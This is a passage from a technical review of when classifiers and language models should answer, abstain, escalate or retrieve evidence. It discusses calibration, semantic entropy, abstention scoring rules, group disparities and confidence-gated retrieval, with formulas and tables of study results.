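MedFuse's results for individual conditions follow the same pattern:

| Condition | Prevalence | AUROC | Selective AUROC | Selective AUROC with up-weighting |
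|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute cerebrovascular disease | 8% | 0.856 | 0.560 | 0.872 |
| Diabetes with complications | 12% | 0.855 | 0.676 | 0.901 |
| Shock | 18% | 0.820 | 0.748 | 0.886 |
| Respiratory failure | 28% | 0.817 | 0.872 | 0.826 |
| Disorders of lipid metabolism | 41% | 0.696 | 0.766 | 0.733 |

Abstention raised the AUROC for all eight conditions with a prevalence of at least 28%, and up-weighting lowered their selective AUROC. The other 17 conditions all had a prevalence below 24%. Abstention lowered the AUROC for 15 of them, and up-weighting raised the selective AUROC for all 17. Few of the individual changes from up-weighting were statistically significant, but such a clean split by prevalence is unlikely to be due to chance. Lechuga López and colleagues note that the AUROC collapses at extreme thresholds, when few patients from one class remain. Prevalence probably explains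 much of what they attribute to miscalibration.

The study still shows that abstention based on confidence can miss rare diagnoses. Its figures imply that MedFuse gave patients with a heart attack an average predicted risk of about 13%, compared with 8% for other patients. With a confidence threshold of 0.75, the model would probably answer "no" for most patients with a heart attack instead of abstaining. The average AUROC and ECE don't show this, just as the pooled ECE in *Safety-Flag* didn't show how many harmful posts a moderator missed.

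A rule that weighs the harm of a miss would catch more of them. With the costs from the fraud example, it would accept a "no" only when the risk is at most 5%. It would send the average heart-attack patient to a doctor, but also the average patient without a heart attack, because the model barely separates the two. Such a rule also needs a separate probability for each condition. The medical decision model in *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) returns one for every finding on an X-ray, so software can escalate the findings one by one.

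### Wider accuracy gaps between groups

Abstention can also widen the accuracy gap between groups of people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) covers five datasets in which a misleading clue often accompanies the right answer. For example, doctors commonly treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in untreated patients. The paper groups cases by their true label and whether the clue is present. One such group is patients with fluid but no tube or other support device.

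Average accuracy rose with abstention on all five datasets. In the group with the lowest initial accuracy, the results varied:

- On CelebA, where the model judges hair colour from photographs of faces, accuracy fell as the model abstained more.
- On MultiNLI, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another, reducing overall coverage to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75%. In the next-worst group, accuracy rose from 77% to 95%.
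- On the other three, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

To test whether abstention favoured some groups, Jones and colleagues compared each model with a hypothetical one that kept the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chose which ones to keep at random, regardless of group. The worst group did substantially better under random choice, so abstaining based on the models' confidence favoured the groups that were already ahead.

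Their explanation uses the margin $m$, which equals the confidence for a right answer and minus the confidence for a wrong one. Confidence here is on a scale where zero means the model is completely unsure. At a threshold $\tau$, the accuracy among accepted answers is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{\Pr(m \ge \tau)}{\Pr(m \ge \tau) + \Pr(m \le -\tau)}.$$

Suppose the margins in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In a group with a mean margin of 1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 increases accuracy from 84% to 96%. In a group with a mean of −0.25, it lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%, because most of the confident answers are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that for symmetric distributions that meet a mild condition on their shape, accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if at least half of the answers were right to begin with, and never rises otherwise.

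A group that starts above 50% accuracy can still fall further behind. If the model is right 70% of the time in the worst group and 95% of the time elsewhere, the worst group can do as well as it would under random choice only if answers with almost no confidence are at least six times as common in that group as elsewhere.

Because the groups depend on the true label, even a calibrated model can become less accurate in one of them when it abstains. In the example with risks of 2%, 10% and 60%, the calibrated model identifies 60 of the 102 ill patients before abstention. After abstention, it misses all 22 ill patients who remain. These misses are harmful, but they aren't evidence of miscalibration. Testing for miscalibration requires groups that are known before the diagnosis, such as all patients without a support device.

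Jones and colleagues reduced the gaps with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains a model to minimize the loss in its worst group instead of the average loss. Worst-group accuracy then rose consistently as coverage fell, about as fast as with the random choice, although small gaps remained on two datasets.

### Unequal abstention and discrimination law

In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ask when unequal abstention would be unlawful in the United Kingdom. They consider a loan officer or judge who sees a model's prediction only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. They assume the model is calibrated overall but not within each group. Loan applicants from groups with sparse credit records would more often be assessed by an officer who sees no prediction, wait longer and depend on that officer's judgement.

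Sargeant and colleagues find indirect discrimination more plausible here than direct discrimination, because uncertainty isn't a close enough proxy for a characteristic such as race or sex. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule is unlawful if it puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. A lender would have to explain why less discriminatory alternatives were not enough. These include recalibration, separate thresholds for each group, and showing the uncertain prediction with a warning. Sargeant and colleagues consider the warning legally safer than withholding the prediction, but leave open whether it leads to better decisions.

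Public bodies also have a duty to investigate possible discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to check its facial recognition software for bias. The court did not require proof that the software was biased. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that a public body would probably also breach the duty if it bought a tool without asking about its calibration within groups. Their case studies are hypothetical, so they don't show how often abstention has this effect.

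### The cost of treating groups separately

For 1,000 tickets from the opening example, with an error cost of 4 and an escalation cost of 1, the main options compare as follows:

| Policy | Escalated, A | Escalated, B | Errors, A | Errors, B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled confidence, threshold 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 150 | 800 |
| Separate calibration, threshold 0.75 | 0 | 500 | 50 | 0 | 700 |
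| Equal coverage of 50% | 250 | 250 | 25 | 75 | 900 |

Separate calibration changes the confidence to 0.90 for group A and 0.70 for group B, so one threshold works for both. Keeping the raw confidence and raising group B's threshold above 0.80 leads to the same decisions. Both approaches minimize the total cost, but they make everyone in group B wait for a person. Equal coverage shares the waiting, but it costs more than never escalating because half of the reviews go to tickets that didn't need them. Group B also still has three times as many errors as group A, and changing the coverage cannot narrow the gap in error rates because the confidence doesn't rank tickets within a group.

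Treating groups separately also requires labelled cases from each one. Estimating an accuracy of 70% to within 5 percentage points, just enough to distinguish it from a threshold of 0.75, takes about 320 cases at 95% confidence. If the group makes up 2% of traffic, a random sample would need about 16,000 cases to include that many. Splitting the data further, by both diagnosis and patient group, quickly leaves too few cases for a reliable fit.

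Calibration maps and thresholds that differ by group also require the system to know each person's group when it decides. This is easy for ticket types but often difficult for ethnicity or disability. The system can also treat two people with the same raw score differently because of a protected characteristic. UK law allows almost no justification for direct discrimination, so a separate threshold for women could create a legal risk if it put them at a disadvantage. Group DRO needs group labels only during training, so it avoids group-specific rules when making decisions.

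## When a language model should answer or abstain

Most of the systems discussed so far choose from a fixed list, so each possible answer has one probability. A language model that writes free text can express the same answer in many ways, and it assigns a separate probability to each wording. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 30%, "The capital is Paris" 15% and "Lyon" 5%. A system that answers only when a single wording has a probability of at least 0.75 would abstain, even though the model gives the same answer 95% of the time.

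Recalibration can't fully fix this, because the number of natural wordings for an answer differs between questions. There are only a few ways to write a year, but hundreds of ways to describe the cause of a war. Even if the model is equally confident in both answers, its description of the cause will have a much lower text probability. Text probabilities can therefore rank answers in the wrong order, as well as being on the wrong scale.

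### Agreement in meaning

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings. Their method samples several answers to a question and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which a second model judges. If $n_k$ of $K$ samples fall into group $k$, the semantic entropy is

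$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{K}.$$

This version needs only the text of the answers. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the result by $\log K$, so the score runs from 0 when all samples agree to 1 when they all differ. If seven of ten samples share one meaning, the score is 0.27 when the other three share another meaning and 0.41 when they all differ. Using the fraction of samples with the most common meaning as the confidence would give 0.7 in both cases.

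Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on token probabilities and 0.698 for P(True). In P(True), the model is asked whether a proposed answer is true, and the probability of the word "True" is the score. The models were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are far behind current ones. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its gap with semantic entropy may be smaller today.

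Like simple agreement, semantic entropy misses errors that the model repeats every time. It detects only errors that vary between samples, as when a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. It can also group answers incorrectly. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when a television service had launched, their method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain.

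A longer text can mix true and false claims. The researchers split biographies written by GPT-4 into factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. On 150 claims about 21 people, this method detected false claims better than asking the model directly whether each one was true, but it takes many more model calls than a single answer.

The three signals have different problems as inputs to a threshold:

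| Signal | What it needs | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Access to the model's probabilities | Falls when there are many ways to word an answer |
| Stated confidence | One more question to the model | Often high whether or not the answer is right |
| Semantic entropy | Several samples and a way to compare meanings | Misses repeated errors and is not a probability |

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) tested five models on 10,000 reasoning problems. Most stated confidences were above 0.90, although accuracy varied considerably. A confidence threshold of 0.75 would accept almost all of those answers. Semantic entropy has no natural threshold. An entropy score of 0.27 can't be compared with the 0.75 confidence threshold until someone has used labelled cases to measure how often answers with that score are right.

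### A scoring rule for abstention

How often a model abstains also depends on what its developers reward. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-t/(1-t)$ for an error, with the threshold $t$ stated in the question. If the chance of being correct is $p$, the expected score for answering is

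$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

Answering has a positive expected score only when the probability of being correct, $p$, exceeds the threshold, $t$. The penalty for an error is 1 point at a threshold of 0.50, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 0.90.

The rule is the earlier cost calculation in another form. At a threshold of 0.75, abstaining earns 1 point less than a correct answer and an error earns 4 points less, which are the costs in the running example. These are the scores for its 1,000 cases:

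| Threshold | Penalty | Calibrated | +0.20 | Always answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 780 | 780 | 780 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 580 | 560 | 560 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 380 | 260 | 120 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 200 | −100 | −1,200 |

At a threshold of 0.90, the overconfident version answers 700 cases, because its two best groups both have a confidence of 1.00. Its 80 errors lose 720 points, more than its 620 correct answers gain, so it would score higher by never answering.

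The first row is plain accuracy, which gives no points for abstaining and deducts none for errors, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". If the calibrated version kept to a threshold of 0.75, it would make only 80 errors, against 220 for the version that always answers, but it would score lower on an accuracy benchmark, with 620 points against 780. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining.

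A low accuracy score can reflect a model's policy on guessing as well as its knowledge. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. But o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors. When each question included its scoring rule, GPT-5-mini was more accurate than o4-mini.

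The same article tests Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with stated thresholds. Kalai and colleagues found that all four abstained more as the threshold rose, but still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were correct, though the models should have answered only when they had a better than 75% chance of being right. They therefore answered too often. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the models were overconfident or ignored their own confidence. Newer models have since replaced all four and may do better.

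The researchers also tried a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. On ordinary SimpleQA, it reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cares about leaderboards would reject it. When the question stated the scoring, the remedy raised every model's score at every penalty. When errors carried no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

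One threshold tests only one decision, so a model could do well at 0.75 and badly at 0.90. Varying the threshold solves this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an error 0 and abstaining $t$, which creates the same incentives, and $t$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A model that answers whenever its confidence $r$ is above $t$ has an expected score of

$$\int_0^r p\,dt + \int_r^1 t\,dt = pr + \frac{1-r^2}{2},$$

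which is highest when $r = p$. The best strategy is then to use the true probability of being correct. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

### How training changes calibration

Training a language model to predict text produces a base model. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example conversations and reinforcement learning.

Base models are often well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, because if raising or lowering all the model's high probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, further training would make that change. A calibrated model can still make false statements. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, a calibrated base model may spread its probability over 365 dates, and whichever date it writes will almost certainly be wrong. Under simplified assumptions, Kalai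 and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model's error rate on such arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training data.

Post-training can damage calibration. The best-known example is in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, where the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the model after reinforcement learning was less so. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on the MMLU exam with six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They also separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, which marks the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The averages over the six models were:

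| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Post-trained, without the chat format | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Post-trained, with the chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

These calibration errors are calculated over the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one. Post-training caused most of the increase in error, and the chat format added a little. People almost always use the post-trained model with the chat format, which is the most accurate configuration but also the worst calibrated.

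To find out why the chat format matters, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was right. Models were more confident when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The difference varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was under 2 points in the larger Llama model and 35 points in the larger Qwen3 model.

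Presenting the model's answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence, and it lowered the average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26. But the experiment presented all four options in turn, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Lowering all confidence scores helps more in that setting than in normal use, where a model mostly assesses answers it chose itself and is more often right. Lowering them there could make the model underconfident. A lower ECE also doesn't establish that the confidence scores got better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

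Calibration also depends on the kind of post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B, with sampled answers grouped by meaning. The base model and a version trained on example answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, further trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, was significantly miscalibrated. Unlike pretraining and training on example answers, DPO does not use a proper scoring rule. Reasoning before the answer can also make a model miscalibrated, possibly because the model can't predict its final answer when it starts to write.

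Studies disagree about whether post-training harms calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-training lowered the ECE and raised the AUROC of Qwen3 models of several sizes, with three ways of measuring confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a much higher ECE after post-training in two models of the same family. Differences in the questions, the prompts or the options scored probably explain the disagreement, so a team can't assume either result will hold for its own task.

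When post-training does cause miscalibration, much of the error is in the scale of the probabilities, which recalibration can correct. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) recalibrates a post-trained model without labelled answers, using a base model's confidence as the reference. With a small Gemma base model as the reference, this method cut GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.070.

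### Whether models use their confidence

A model could have well-calibrated confidence and still ignore it when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran and colleagues test for this in their four-phase experiment, part of which the first section described.

In the first phase, the models answered multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, so that option could not influence their measured confidence. GPT-4o's raw probabilities were far too high, with a fitted temperature of 4.1. The second phase added the option to abstain. GPT-4o's implicit threshold of about 77% would be right if an error were about 4.3 times as bad as abstaining, although nobody had told the model how to weigh the two. The four models in the main analysis abstained on 27% to 82% of questions. A fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4%, too few to analyse.

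In the third phase, steering Gemma 3 27B's confidence up or down greatly changed how often it abstained, but only slightly changed its accuracy on the questions it answered. It was right 53.7% of the time when it answered 93% of the questions, and 59.2% of the time when it answered 33.5%. The extra abstentions therefore removed about 68% of the wrong answers, but also about 60% of the right ones. Gemma's confidence was poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.62.

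The steering result is strong evidence that this internal signal controls abstention, but weaker evidence that the signal estimates the model's chance of being right. The researchers built it by contrasting questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions on which it barely did, so part of the signal may be a preference for answering. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstention option to the real answers. But Gemma always picks its most probable option, so this shift is almost the same thing as the change in behaviour.

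In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to abstain below a given confidence. For GPT-4o, the instructed threshold $T$ at which a question with recalibrated confidence $c$ was equally likely to get an answer or an abstention was roughly

$$T = 1.8\,c - 98,$$

with both in per cent. At a confidence of 80%, the model was already abstaining half the time when the instructed threshold was only 46%. A prompt that asks for 75% confidence would in effect impose a threshold of about 96%. Abstaining meant asking an all-knowing model for help, which may have made it more attractive. The slope of 1.8 was also specific to GPT-4o. It was 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma, so a threshold written into a prompt has to be tested again for every model.

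#### What stated confidence predicts

Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to state its confidence. These statements were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they improved predictions of when the model would abstain.

Kumaran (2026) followed this up in June in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence before it was told that it could abstain. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Across eight models and four benchmarks, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Recalibrated token probabilities predicted the two about equally well.

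This difference could arise even if stated confidence measured only correctness. If a model abstained whenever its stated confidence was below 70%, that confidence would predict abstention perfectly, however often the answers were right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability explained. In the four models that did not reason before answering, the rest still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Stated confidence thus includes a willingness to commit to an answer that is separate from the evidence for it. The test assumes that token probability captures most of the evidence, which is plausible because it ranked these models' answers better than stated confidence did.

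The gap between predicting the choice and predicting correctness was just as large in four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. In these models, however, stated confidence ranked answers better than token probability did in four of seven comparisons. The token probability of the final answer captures little of the uncertainty in a long chain of reasoning.

Kumaran could predict Gemma 4's later choice from its internal state just after it had answered, with an AUROC of about 0.94, but the AUROC for predicting whether the answer was correct was 0.66. The two studies suggest that models use an internal confidence signal that is only loosely related to correctness. A caller who withholds answers with low stated confidence will often withhold the ones the model would have withheld anyway.

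### Announcing the payoffs

Telling a model how each outcome is scored can improve its policy without retraining. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that assigns 1 point to a correct answer, −1 to an error and 0.4 to "I don't know". The prompt also instructs the model to state its confidence and includes principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering has an expected score of $2p - 1$, so the model should answer when $p$ is at least 70%.

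After each abstention, the researchers made the model give its best guess, which shows whether it was withholding wrong answers or just answering less. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini performed as follows. The last column applies the announced payoffs to each method's results:

| Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53.3% | −0.05 |
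| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% | 0.45 |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 0.37 |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 0.34 |

I-CALM did much better than asking the plain question, but it earned less than the 0.40 that always abstaining would have earned. As in the tests by Kalai and colleagues, the model kept answering when its chance of being right was too low. The short instruction to say "I don't know" earned the most here, but it is unreliable because it made Llama 3 8B abstain on 99.8% of questions.

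Zong and colleagues set the threshold on stated confidence to match I-CALM's coverage, so those two rows compare how well the methods rank answers. With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini ranked its answers slightly worse, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama ranked theirs better. GPT-5 mini's stated confidence did become better calibrated, with its ECE falling from 0.172 to 0.104. I-CALM's most consistent benefit is therefore to how often models abstain, since they do so on a substantial share of questions without the extreme refusals that the simpler instruction can cause.

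### Abstaining part-way through reasoning

Models that reason at length can generate thousands of tokens before giving a wrong answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) let the system abstain at any point. They train a small network to estimate the chance that the final answer will be correct, using the model's internal state after each token. The system then applies the usual threshold rule after every token instead of once at the end. If a correct answer is worth 1, an error 0 and abstaining $r$, it stops and abstains as soon as the estimate falls below $r$.

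If the estimates are accurate, this rule never does worse on average than always finishing the answer, but it can stop too early. Suppose abstaining is worth 0.40 and a half-finished solution has a 35% chance of success. The next step is equally likely to show that the approach works, which raises the chance to 70%, or that it has failed. Stopping now earns 0.40, but waiting one step and then deciding earns 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.55 on average. Davidov and colleagues prove that the rule does at least as well as a single check at a fixed point if unpromising solutions never recover in this way before the check. If some do recover, the rule may still do as well or better, but the proof does not guarantee it.

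In their experiments, the benefit of checking continuously outweighed this risk. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, Phi-3 solved 16% of the problems when it answered all of them. When it abstained on 90% of them, 64% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other methods. Qwen2.5 solved 43% of all the problems, and 91% of its remaining answers were right at the same abstention rate, compared with 75% for the other methods. Because every method abstained on the same share of problems, these gains show that the method was better at ranking answers by how likely they were to be right. A perfect ranking would have reached 100% for both models, so Phi-3's estimates still ranked many wrong answers too high.

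The method also saves computing time, though less than methods that decide from the question alone, before the model starts to write. When the system abstained on 10% of problems, it saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as those methods. The small network needs labelled problems and access to the model's internal state, so most customers of commercial models can't use it.

### Training for selective prediction

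Standard reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a model when the answer it samples is correct. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain why this encourages overconfidence. Suppose that after reasoning, answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B has a 30% chance. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3 will be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Giving A a probability of 1 raises this to 70%, so the reward pushes the model towards certainty.

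Their method, post-rationale distribution optimization (PRDO), uses the Brier score instead. If the model gives option $k$ a probability $u_k$ and the right answer is $y$, the score is

$$J = 2u_y - \sum_k u_k^2.$$

In the example, reporting probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 gives an expected score of 0.58, while reporting certainty in A gives only 0.40. The scoring rule is proper, and for a single yes/no judgement it creates the same incentive as the random thresholds described earlier.

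PRDO samples four chains of reasoning for each question and scores the probabilities after each chain separately. Scoring their average would let errors cancel out. Two chains that gave answer A probabilities of 1.0 and 0.4 would score as well as two that both gave 0.7, but a system that runs the model once would get a probability that is too high or too low.

Gao and colleagues compared PRDO with GRPO, a standard method that rewards correct answers, on four models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. They applied temperature scaling to both, which removed most of the simple errors of scale from the comparison. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, PRDO was still better at ranking wrong answers below right ones, and it also improved accuracy. With the error rate among answered questions held at 20%, PRDO answered a larger share of the questions, by 12 to 38 percentage points. Those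 figures use the best threshold for the test questions, so a threshold chosen in advance would probably achieve less.

The better ranking carried over to two tasks that the models had not trained on. However, the models are much smaller than the leading ones, and the results were mixed on judging whether a proposed solution to a mathematics problem was correct. On that task, the ranking could improve while accuracy over all cases fell. Such a model is better suited to a system that can abstain than to one that has to answer every question.

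## When a language model should retrieve

When a model is unsure of an answer, it can retrieve evidence before abstaining. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it ranks as most relevant to the prompt, and the model answers again. Searching takes time and money, and the passages can be irrelevant or misleading, so many systems retrieve only when the model's confidence is low.

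### Low confidence as a trigger

An early method of this kind is FLARE (forward-looking active retrieval), introduced in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023). It builds a long answer one sentence at a time:

1. The model drafts the next sentence.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability above a threshold, the sentence stays.
3. Otherwise, the software uses the draft as a search query, adds the passages it finds to the prompt, and has the model write the sentence again.
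4. The cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

Searching with the draft helps because later sentences often need facts that the original question doesn't mention. The trigger relies on the premise that a low probability usually means the model lacks knowledge. But token probabilities also fall when a sentence has several good wordings. Checking every token also makes long sentences more likely to trigger a search. If each token had an independent 3% chance of falling below the threshold, a 30-token sentence would trigger a search 60% of the time.

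Later methods use other signals. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes SeaKR, which uses the model's internal states to decide when to retrieve, and Self-RAG, which trains the model to write special tokens when it needs evidence. The system in *Retrieval as a Decision* (Wang, Wei and Ling, 2025) decides only once whether to retrieve, based on the first 20 tokens of a draft answer. Repeating the check during generation with the same threshold made the system retrieve much more often but hardly improved its accuracy.

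### The expected gain from retrieving

Confidence estimates whether the current answer is right. The decision to retrieve depends on how much more likely the next answer is to be right. Let $p$ be the probability that the current answer is right, $r$ the chance that retrieval corrects it if it is wrong, and $h$ the chance that retrieval spoils it if it is right. The expected gain in correctness is

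$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,h.$$

If an error costs $c_w$ and a retrieval costs $c_r$, a system that must answer should retrieve when $c_w\,\Delta > c_r$. If $r$ and $h$ are the same for every question, this becomes a threshold on confidence:

$$p < \frac{r - c_r/c_w}{r + h}.$$

Suppose an error adds a loss of 4, as in the running example, and a retrieval adds a loss of 0.2. If retrieval corrects half of the wrong answers and makes a tenth of the right ones wrong, the system should retrieve whenever its confidence is below 0.75.

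The values of $r$ and $h$ vary between questions. A support system might have 70% confidence about a refund rule that the company handbook covers, so that $r$ is 0.5 and $h$ is 0.1. Retrieval then gains 0.08, which is worth 0.32, enough to justify retrieving. The same system might have 20% confidence about a fault that no document describes, so that $r$ is 0.05 and $h$ is 0.1. The gain is then only 0.02, worth 0.08. The system should retrieve only for the first question, although it is much less confident about the second.

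The option to escalate changes the calculation again. If $p'$ is the confidence after retrieval and $c_\ell$ the cost of an escalation, retrieving is worthwhile when

$$c_r + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\min\{c_w(1-p'),\,c_\ell\}\bigr] < \min\{c_w(1-p),\,c_\ell\}.$$

Without retrieval, a system with a confidence of 0.60 would escalate, at a loss of 1. Retrieving adds a loss of 0.2, and answering with 95% confidence has an expected loss of 0.2. If retrieval settles half of such questions with that confidence and the rest still go to a person, the expected loss falls to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.80. If it settles only one in twenty, the expected loss rises to 1.16, and the system should escalate immediately.

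A threshold on confidence can still work without separate estimates of $r$ and $h$. Wang and colleagues state the condition, which they call usefulness calibration. For some threshold $\tau_*$ on the uncertainty $U$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid U \le \tau_*] \le 0 \le \mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid U > \tau_*].$$

Retrieval must therefore help on average above the threshold but not below it. This seems to hold in the PopQA test. Qwen2.5-7B answered 20.0% of questions correctly without retrieval and 14.6% when it always retrieved. With a gate that retrieved for 12.4% of the questions, it answered 23.0% correctly. Retrieving for the other questions too would have lowered accuracy by 8.4 percentage points.

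*Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found a different result on mathematics problems, using a model that chose to retrieve for 38.8% of the problems in MATH-500. The model correctly answered 25 problems that it got wrong without retrieval, but it also got 25 problems wrong that it had answered correctly without retrieval. Its decision not to retrieve was a good sign that its answer was correct, so it was choosing to retrieve on hard problems, but the passages didn't improve its accuracy overall.

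### Matched trajectory replay

Recalibration changes when a confidence trigger starts a search, but a live experiment can't easily isolate this effect because each extra search also changes the evidence and the answers. In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, Chhikara (2026) avoids this problem by collecting all the answers first. Chhikara prepared three batches of passages for each question and recorded the model's answer and stated confidence with zero, one, two and all three batches. Two copies of the same controller, the software that decides what to do next, then stepped through these stored answers. One used the raw confidence and the other used a recalibrated version, so any difference in their decisions came only from the change in score.

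The controller follows a fixed policy:

- If confidence is at least 0.7, it gives the current answer.
- If confidence is lower and batches remain, it retrieves the next one.
- After the third batch, it abstains if confidence is 0.3 or lower and escalates if it is between 0.3 and 0.7.

Chhikara tested Mistral Small 4, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B on 1,852 questions from HotpotQA and 605 from the harder MuSiQue, all of which require combining several facts. Chhikara recalibrated each model's confidence with its own isotonic regression, fitted on 4,910 other questions from both datasets before any retrieval. Each cell below gives the result with raw confidence, then with recalibrated confidence. The last column shows results for a system that always retrieves all three batches before answering.

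| Model and dataset | Accuracy of answers given | Coverage | Correct, all questions | Retrievals per question | Correct, always three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 42.1% → 83.1% | 100.0% → 55.7% | 42.1% → 46.3% | 0.07 → 2.44 | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS, HotpotQA | 70.9% → 89.0% | 99.6% → 88.5% | 70.7% → 78.7% | 0.44 → 1.43 | 89.3% |
| Qwen3, HotpotQA | 60.9% → 79.9% | 99.9% → 95.0% | 60.9% → 75.9% | 0.42 → 1.40 | 87.5% |
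| Mistral, MuSiQue | 15.9% → 45.5% | 99.7% → 7.3% | 15.9% → 3.3% | 0.26 → 2.92 | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS, MuSiQue | 49.9% → 80.3% | 91.4% → 36.0% | 45.6% → 28.9% | 1.16 → 2.59 | 61.7% |
| Qwen3, MuSiQue | 43.7% → 59.5% | 95.4% → 65.3% | 41.7% → 38.8% | 1.10 → 2.14 | 60.3% |

Recalibration made the controller's answers more accurate in all six cases, but it always lowered coverage and increased retrieval. The share of all questions answered correctly rose on HotpotQA and fell on MuSiQue. Recalibration applies the same increasing function to a model's confidence at every stage, so a higher threshold on the raw confidence would have produced the same answers and retrievals.

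#### Mistral on MuSiQue

Mistral's raw confidence was so high that the controller immediately answered almost every MuSiQue question. It gave 603 answers, of which 96 (15.9%) were right. With recalibrated confidence, it retrieved nearly three batches per question and gave only 44 answers, of which 20 (45.5%) were right. Coverage fell from 99.7% to 7.3%, and the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 15.9% to 3.3%.

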